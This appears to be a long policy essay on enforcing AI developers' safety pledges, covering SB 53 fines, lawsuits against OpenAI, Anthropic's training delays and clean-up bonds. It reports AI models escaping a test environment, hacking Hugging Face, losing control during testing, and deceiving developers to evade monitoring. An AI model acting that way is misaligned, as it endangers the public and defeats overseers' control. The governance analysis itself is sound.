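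In August, some 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of a "failure to honour" its commitments and "a troubling breach of trust" (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers, among them the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. However, Google also said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release.

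Google could almost certainly have published the model card on time. By its own account it had tested the model before release, so it mainly needed to write up the results, delaying the launch if necessary. Google said at launch that the model beat its competitors on common benchmarks, and a three-week delay would have used up some of that lead. Nobody outside the company knows how much the delay would have hurt Google, or whether managers considered it. The card may have been late because it was a low priority. But Google also said that it would release a fuller safety report only "once per model family", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, which sounds more like a policy than an oversight. Google received bad press and an angry letter, but it lost no collateral because it had posted none.

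It is less clear that Google broke its commitments. Neither set of commitments gives a deadline for documentation. One paragraph of the Seoul text requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but not to publish the assessment by then. PauseAI accused Google only of violating the "spirit" of that paragraph. The group had a stronger case on another paragraph, which requires companies to explain how, "if at all", governments are involved in their risk assessments. Google had not done so in any of the reports it published by June.

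The terms of a deposit should also account for late performance. If Google would have lost a deposit only by never publishing a card, it could have waited three weeks without losing any money. A fixed penalty for missing the deadline would have given it a reason to publish on time, but no reason to hurry once it was late. To discourage long delays, the amount forfeited would have to grow with each day of delay.

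### Why a breach is hard to prove

Gemini's card was a public, dated document, but most of the other promises are much harder to judge. Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording in the frameworks made it hard to tell whether companies had kept their commitments. The White House text is also vague. For instance, it includes a commitment to "protect children" but does not define what would be enough. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for this commitment because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

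The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of their 480 judgements (about one in four). That rate is reasonable for research, because the group could discuss each case and a wrong score cost nobody any money. If a deposit had depended on each judgement, the companies would have had good grounds to contest many of the scores.

A high score can also mean less than it seems. OpenAI got full marks for sharing information, partly because it had an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. But it later told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information about threats and vulnerabilities, but did not disclose which companies had shared what. Wang and colleagues add that, even without a pledge, companies might have taken many of the steps they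 received credit for.

Low scores are ambiguous too, because a company that keeps its excellent security secret gets the same zero as a company with none. The July 2023 version of the promises also covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that never built one could argue that it had nothing to comply with.

The promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit should be the easiest of these to enforce, since it had a date and anyone could look for the document. But trackers disagreed about whether Z.ai had published one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded in November 2025 that it had. A month later METR listed the company among those that had not, and by July 2026 the institute agreed with METR. Anyone holding a deposit from Z.ai would have faced the same disagreement when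 deciding whether to return it.

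## California's fine for breaking a published safety framework

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can owe the state up to $1 million per violation. The act also sets deadlines for reports like Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and allows fines for missing them. When Google was late with that report, no law set a deadline for it and no regulator could fine the company for the delay.

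### How a framework becomes a legal duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control.

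The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of model weights, but the act leaves developers to set the thresholds and safeguards. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A developer need not promise to halt training at any threshold, but if its framework contains such a promise, breaking it is now illegal.

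A large developer must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it did under its framework, including the results, by the day it releases a new model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how well it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

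The penalty depends on the severity of the violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so if a developer sells a model for 100 days without a safeguard it promised, a court might count one violation or 100.

Some of the act's other provisions make it more likely that violations will be detected. A developer must not stop employees who work on safety risks from telling the attorney general about a violation, or punish them for doing so. It must also give them an anonymous way to report violations internally. OpenAI's old exit agreements put departing employees' shares at risk if they criticised the company. It would be hard for OpenAI to defend using those agreements against someone who made such a report.

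### What $1 million can deter

Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026, or about $1 million every 38 minutes. Even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer takes in $1 million in under 18 hours.

It is better to compare the fine with what a developer gains from the breach. Suppose a new model will add $1 billion a year to a developer's profits, but a safeguard that its framework requires will take another three weeks. Waiting costs 3/52 of $1 billion, or about $58 million. The fine replaces *D* in the decision rule, although the developer puts up nothing in advance. If the developer has an even chance of paying the $1 million maximum for one violation, the expected fine is $500,000. It will release the model early unless it expects to lose more than about $57 million in other ways. The fine alone would deter it only if the maximum were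 above about $116 million, or if the state could prove more than about 116 violations.

California considered larger penalties. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million during drafting, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

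New York also settled on low fines. Its RAISE Act, as agreed by the governor and legislators in December 2025, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, starting in 2027. The version the legislature first passed allowed up to $10 million and $30 million. By contrast, since August 2026, Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

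The table applies each maximum to a developer with $14 billion in revenue that spent $500 million on computing for the model.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation | $50 million | $25 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), repeat violation | $150 million | $75 million |
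| EU AI Act | $420 million | $210 million |

Only the last two exceed the $58 million the developer would gain by not waiting. The odds are invented, and a regulator may well be slower to impose a very large fine than a small one.

SB 53 can still deter breaches that save little money. Writing up safety tests on time surely costs much less than $1 million, so a fine of that size should prevent a delay like Google's if the developer expects the state to enforce the law. Being found to have broken the law would probably also hurt a company's reputation more than breaking a promise would, and some managers will obey a law regardless of the fine.

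A law can also reduce what a careful developer loses by waiting, if it makes rivals take the same precautions. In August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin (2026). OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules could also protect the company's lead by hindering competitors. At present, SB 53 does little to hold rivals to the same precautions, because each developer can write a framework as strict or as lenient as it likes.

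### Threats to the state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 was still in force when Forlini wrote about it in September 2026. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball reports that by October companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out. That framework is voluntary, so it doesn't displace companies' duties under state law either.

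A lawsuit over a different California law may be a greater threat to SB 53. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to a legal commentary by Sokhansanj, the company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and the Fifth by forcing it to disclose trade secrets. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undermine other disclosure laws too. The Fifth Amendment argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. But if the courts struck down the duty to publish a framework, the state would find it much harder to enforce the duty to follow one.

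### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project made the first public allegation in February 2026, about six weeks after the act took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as high-risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

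OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, did not have that ability. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

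If OpenAI's reading of its framework is right, the safeguards were not required and OpenAI did not default. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI defaulted even though it could have kept its promise by delaying the release. Even then, the default was strategic only if OpenAI knew what its framework required, because a company that sincerely misreads its own rules hasn't weighed whether to follow them.

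The timing of OpenAI's clarification still matters because the company explained its framework in a way that excused the model just as it released it. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. But they also tend to interpret laws that impose penalties in the defendant's favour. Nobody knows which approach a court would take to a framework that the defendant wrote and the state enforces.

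### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. Under the framework, OpenAI assesses each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then assigns the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier determines the safeguards.

Forlini reported in September that OpenAI had published no tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had by then broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI, which had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, said it was "confident" that it complied. The Midas Project objected that the older framework includes no assessment for loss of control, even though OpenAI's models had escaped from a test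 environment in July.

This allegation looks stronger than the first because it depends less on disputed wording. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but SB 53 separately requires it to publish a summary of the assessments and their results by the day of release. OpenAI would have to argue that the other tests it published were a sufficient summary, or that it had lawful grounds for redacting the rest.

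Compliance might have taken very little work, since OpenAI could have added four ratings to a report it was already writing. Confusion between two overlapping frameworks is therefore a plausible explanation for the omission. However, the loss-of-control rating may have been more burdensome, because a high tier would have committed OpenAI to stronger safeguards.

### What California has done since

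California had announced no penalty over either allegation by early December 2026. In September, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said the department was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with state law.

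On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 punishes breaking a published framework, but the complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead.

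SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may be part of the reason. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury or amounts to a catastrophe. According to the State Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories during drafting to incidents that actually cause harm. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of them. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

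OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem and that the state was singling the company out, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it had published since the attack.

### Rewriting the framework before breaking it

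SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its current framework but lets the developer change it. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no regulator has to approve either.

Suppose a framework requires outside testers to approve a model's safeguards before release if the model scores above 50 on a test of hacking ability. A new model scores 60, and approval will take three weeks. If the developer releases the model without approval, it risks a fine. If it first raises the threshold to 70, it can release the model the same day and keep the $58 million from the earlier example. It might wait up to 30 days to publish its reasons, by which time the testers would have finished. The state could argue that the old text applied until the developer published the new one, but the developer could avoid that dispute by publishing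 the new text and its reasons immediately.

Neither a higher fine nor a deposit lost only on breach would solve the problem that a developer can openly rewrite its framework instead of breaching it. Let *R*′ be the value of the reputation, staff and customers that the developer loses by doing so. Rewriting is worthwhile for the developer whenever the compliance cost is greater than *R*′, whatever the fine for a breach.

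A notice period would help more. If a weaker threshold took effect only 90 days after publication, the developer in the example would do better to wait three weeks for the testers. But a developer would also have to wait 90 days to drop a rule that had turned out to be pointless. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks whatever their own frameworks require, so weakening a framework does not remove the duty. Regulators then have to decide what counts as enough, which California left to the developers.

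### Anthropic's separate compliance document

Anthropic also has separate documents for its legal duties and its voluntary policy. Williams and Freund note that it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under the law. In February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, SB 53 was already in force, but the pledge was in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

A company has good reason to keep its legal compliance document separate from its voluntary safety policy. The compliance document has to cover whatever the law covers, while the policy can concentrate on the risks the company considers most dangerous. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, for example, dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. All of these fall within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so the compliance document has to address them.

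But the division also lets a developer make its most ambitious promises outside the legal document, where breaking them carries no fine. If breaking a promise in the legal document can cost $1 million, the company's lawyers will tend to keep that document modest. OpenAI's legal document, however, included a rating for loss of control that its main framework lacked.

SB 53 may still apply, at least in part, to the voluntary policy even though it has a separate title. The law defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk, so California could use it against a company that falsely claimed to be following a voluntary policy.

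### Penalties for misleading the public

Consumer protection law can apply to promises outside the statutory framework. California's Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation by each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each entity, the penalties would total only $400,000. But courts can also count each misleading message as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for marketing pelvic mesh implants to patients and doctors through many thousands of misleading communications.

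Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits it made from the alleged violations. This fits the decision rule better than a fixed fine, because the penalty grows with the gain. If a developer were certain to lose everything it made by breaking a promise, it would have no financial reason to break it. But a court would struggle to determine how much of a model's profit came from skipping a safeguard.

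Other states have brought similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The state's attorney general also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A manager whose own money is at risk may be less willing to break a pledge than a company that can pay a fine out of revenue.

Duball reports that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and other developers. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 after the commission accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

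However, deception law has the same gap as SB 53, because a company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it usually hasn't deceived anyone about what it will do next.

### Investors, contracts and negligence

Investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important to the value of its shares. For a company worth more than a trillion dollars, a 1% fall in the share price is a loss of over $10 billion, more than 10,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. But courts often dismiss claims about broad statements such as "safety is our priority", because a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on them. These lawsuits also protect shareholders, who may have profited from the breach, and help the public only if the share price falls.

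A published framework is not normally a contract, because nobody gave the developer anything in return for it. Someone who suffered a loss by relying on a clear promise may still have a claim, but a clause that lets the developer amend the promise makes that claim much harder to prove. A large customer could write the framework into its contract with the developer, perhaps fixing the version in force at signing, and then cancel or sue if the developer broke that version. But damages would normally cover only the customer's own losses, and courts limit the penalties that parties can agree on in advance.

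As Wildeford pointed out, a widely adopted voluntary pledge can also affect what counts as negligence by helping to define reasonable care. A company's own policy can be evidence too, but US courts generally don't treat it as conclusive, partly because that would penalise companies for setting themselves high standards.

The argument is weaker if developers withdraw their pledges together, because a defendant can then point out that no other developer pauses either. But common practice does not settle the question. In *T. J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

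SB 53 grew out of voluntary practice. The legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", and it made them compulsory. A developer that expects its promises to become law has a reason to promise less, but also a reason to promise things that it already does and its rivals do not.

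## Anthropic's unpledged delays in 2026

Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for promising too little. In 2026 Anthropic twice delayed its most capable models without having promised to. It kept its Mythos-class models from the general public from February, the month it withdrew its pledge to pause, to June. On 30 November it announced that it would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

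### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that research. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed the statement.

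The signers wrote that each company was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. North and South face the same problem in the earlier game, where each prefers mutual restraint to a race but loses if it holds back alone.

In September Amodei proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted to slow down because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

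Under the plan, each company would first give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, so the slowdown still depended on other companies and governments.

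Amodei also wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Anthropic pledged that same year to pause, but only if its safety measures fell behind.

Sam Altman of OpenAI took a similar position. He told staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other developers, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he expected doing so to have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. He backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

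An agreement to slow down might be illegal, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Free Press Journal noted that an industry-wide slowdown could face antitrust challenges. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

A company that delays its own model without consulting its rivals takes much less legal risk. A public offer to stop if rivals stop could look more like an invitation to collude. That risk complicates any scheme that relies on rival clauses or joint deposits.

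### Holding back Mythos

Amodei described the first delay in October, while defending Anthropic's response to a backlash over an AI safety bill it had drafted. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially but made AI safer. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February. Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them, because the company wanted stronger safeguards against hacking before offering them to everyone.

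Anthropic's new policy still called for a delay if the company had a clear lead with a highly capable model. But version 3.0 had dropped references to cyber operations, the risk Anthropic cited for withholding Mythos. The company could presumably have released the models earlier, since its partners were already using them.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders cannot easily check that estimate, and he made it while defending the company. The delay may also have helped Anthropic commercially. A developer can use a model in its own research while withholding it from customers, and rivals cannot train on its answers without access to it. Without the delay, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and lost customers if criminals had used Mythos to shut down a hospital.

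A chief executive's list of costly decisions also leaves out the times the company put revenue first. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited Anthropic with sometimes acting well at substantial cost but found other decisions deeply disappointing. He added in a later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that circumstances sometimes force the company's decisions in ways that are not obvious. Still, Anthropic probably gave up a good deal of revenue by withholding a leading model from most customers for four months.

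### The delay announced in November

Amodei announced the second delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the decision and the company wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

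Anthropic planned to use the time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values). According to a list relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), the company would fix security flaws, set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, clean its training data, and replace outside software with its own.

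Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These transfers are probably a better sign of commitment than the delay alone, because the company gives up these employees' work on new models for longer than six weeks.

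Anthropic will also trial a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets this period at 60 to 90 days, to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be almost half its lead. But Amodei expected Anthropic's continuing smaller-scale research to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

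By announcing these terms, Anthropic turned them into pledges. If it begins pretraining in December, or uses a new model for capabilities research on the fifth day, it will break its word. The embedded evaluators it has begun working with should make such a breach easier to detect. However, Anthropic called the waiting period an experiment, so it could end it without breaking a long-term promise. It also decides for itself whether its safety progress is good enough to resume training, and announced no deposit that it would lose by resuming too soon.

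### One day's share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. *AI 개발 늦추겠다는데 주가는 폭등* (김, 2026), a South Korean news report, attributed the rise to the company's emphasis on safety. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) pointed instead to rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break widely used encryption.

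Those rumours had circulated all weekend. On the Monday of the announcement, Reuters also reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Nolan put the rise at roughly 7% when the market opened, so more than half of the day's gain came later. Investors may have needed time to absorb Amodei's essay, or may have been reacting to the encryption news.

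Economists usually start by subtracting the movement of the whole market. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day, which leaves about 14.4 percentage points of Anthropic's 15.86% gain to explain (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). Economists then compare the remainder with the stock's usual daily movements, which were very large for Anthropic. Its shares had gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the announcement (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026), and had fallen more than 10% on the second day after the listing (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, 2026).

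The stock had traded for too few days to measure its usual swings properly. If their typical size (one standard deviation) was 10%, a 95% range for the announcement's effect would be 14.4 ± 19.6 percentage points, from a loss of about 5% to a gain of about 34%. So the announcement might have lowered the price on a day when other news raised it.

If the announcement did raise the price, investors may have inferred that Anthropic was far enough ahead that it could wait, or that Amodei's proposed laws would hinder its competitors, rather than valuing the delay itself.

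The share price does count against the assumption that investors always punish delay, even a short one. If shareholders had thought that losing six weeks would ruin Anthropic's position, the stock would probably not have closed at its highest price since the listing, even with exciting rumours about encryption. Investors might still react badly to a delay of six months, or to one that let a rival overtake the company.

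### Critics who call the step too small

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long the measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models how AI might develop. In the project's model, the six-week postponement delays these capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is presumably so short because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait for the large training run.

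The 14-day waiting period has a larger effect in the model if Anthropic keeps it up while AI progress accelerates. It then delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction and saw some value in practising the method, but he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement.

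These estimates are very uncertain, and they do not count every benefit of the delay. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of the model's weights even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. But the estimates show that a delay can be expensive for a developer while giving the public very little extra time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objected more strongly. He argued that if AI were to escape human control after six more generations of Claude, the 14-day waits would delay this by only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. He criticised Amodei for being unwilling to wait longer without guarantees that competitors would do the same. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

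Amodei rejects calls for a full stop. He says pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the technology has great benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That assurance has no test or deadline, so it would be even harder to enforce than the pledge Anthropic withdrew.

### Restraint that a developer finds worthwhile

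These delays suggest that a developer may hold back without a binding pledge. OpenAI had a pledge that called for a halt, but its two-week pause in August was shorter than either delay. The comparison is rough because the two companies faced different circumstances, but fear of an accident or a theft may have mattered more to both than a written promise.

The delays are also consistent with a less flattering explanation, that a developer delays only when it benefits from doing so. Let *B* be what the developer itself gains from a delay, such as better security, fewer lawsuits and easier recruitment. It will delay without any pledge when *B* is greater than the compliance cost *C*. Suppose a six-week delay would cost it $400 million and bring $500 million in such benefits, while a six-month delay would cost $3 billion and bring $1 billion. Without a pledge, it would choose the six-week delay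 and refuse the six-month one, however much the public would gain from the longer delay. A pledge backed by collateral could change only its decision about the six-month delay.

Amodei has described one of these benefits. He wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became much more interested in the practice once recruits who had turned them down told them why. This is part of what he calls a "race to the top", and it could spread good habits without any binding promise. But it works best for practices that attract recruits, and a pause long enough for the company to lose its lead might drive some recruits away.

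Anthropic also needed to repair its reputation. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. If the November delay was partly a response to this pressure, concern for its reputation can restrain a developer even after it has withdrawn its pledge, though perhaps only enough to quiet its critics.

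The Mythos delay is better evidence than the waiting period that Anthropic will make a real sacrifice, because it lasted about four months and probably used up part of the company's lead. The waiting period is consistent with restraint that requires giving up little, since Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and proposed 60 to 90 for everyone. But Anthropic may also have sincerely believed that waiting longer alone would only let less careful rivals take the lead. It could face a harder test in January. If the safety work is unfinished and a competitor has just released a better model, extending the delay will require a much larger sacrifice than announcing it did.

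## Clean-up bonds for mines and oil wells

Anthropic will forfeit no money if it ends its delay too soon. By contrast, a company that drills for oil on US federal land must post a bond before it breaks ground, and gets it back only after plugging its wells and restoring the site. Mining companies face similar rules. Regulators have decades of experience with these bonds, which secure a promise to do something rather than to repay a debt.

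### Why the money comes first

An oil well or a mine may earn money for decades, but most of the clean-up is due when it stops earning. By then the owner has little commercial reason to spend more on the site, and may have nothing left to spend. Low prices make this worse, because they close wells and bankrupt their owners at the same time.

An owner can also arrange to be unable to pay. It can distribute the profits to shareholders while the well is producing, or sell the well near the end of its life to a company with few assets. The eventual default looks like inability to pay, although someone chose years earlier to leave the company without enough money. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning that a lawsuit against it recovers little. A bond secures the clean-up money while the owner still has it.

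For coal and hardrock mines on federal land, the government requires a bond equal to the full estimated cost of clean-up, according to *Oil and Gas* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The estimate is normally what a contractor would charge the government to do the job.

The company then posts the bond, which for a federal oil lease can be a cashier's check, Treasury securities, a bank's letter of credit, or a surety bond bought from an insurer for a premium. The insurer usually makes the company sign an agreement to repay any claim, so a solvent company still bears the loss if it defaults. If the company goes bankrupt, the insurer bears the loss, so it has good reason to check the company's finances and record before issuing the bond.

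Inspectors decide when the company has finished the clean-up. Federal coal law allows regulators to return the money in stages. They can release 60% of the bond once the company has refilled and reshaped the pit, more when plants are growing, and the rest after a five-year waiting period, or ten years in dry regions. If the company fails to do the work, the regulator takes the bond and hires someone else.

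Suppose a mining company can restore a pit for $15 million with machinery it already has on site, while a contractor would charge the state $20 million. If the company has posted a $20 million bond, it spends $15 million to get $20 million back, so it is better off restoring the pit. With a $12 million bond, it would save $3 million by walking away, and would stay only if it expected to lose more than that in other ways by leaving.

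### What happened when Texas required bonds

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond, which only some had needed before. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law's staggered introduction to measure its effects. Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual operating licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, and firms could not change them. During that year, bonded and unbonded firms were therefore operating at the same time and at the same oil prices.

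Many of the smallest firms left the industry when the rule took effect. The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives exit rates for firms that were already producing before 1997. Overall, 14.9% of them left that year, up from 9.2% the year before. The rate rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth, but only from 7.0% to 7.1% among the largest fifth. The overall rate then fell to 5.5%, so some of the firms that left had probably been close to leaving anyway.

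The bonds were small. GAO describes a Texas scale that starts at $25,000 for up to ten wells. But the smallest fifth of producers each had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year, so a firm that no insurer would cover might have had to post a year's revenue in cash.

Among the smallest 80% of firms, output fell by about 5% when they became bonded, compared with firms not yet bonded. Boomhower found no measurable effect of licence renewal in the years before and after. Most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records. In the smallest 60% of firms, 12.8% of the most productive leases changed hands in the year they became bonded, against 3.9% in neighbouring years. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that that production's cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

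Firms that went out of business after the rule was fully in force left 65% fewer orphan wells (wells abandoned by their owners without plugging) per lease than firms that closed before then. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25%, and blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69%.

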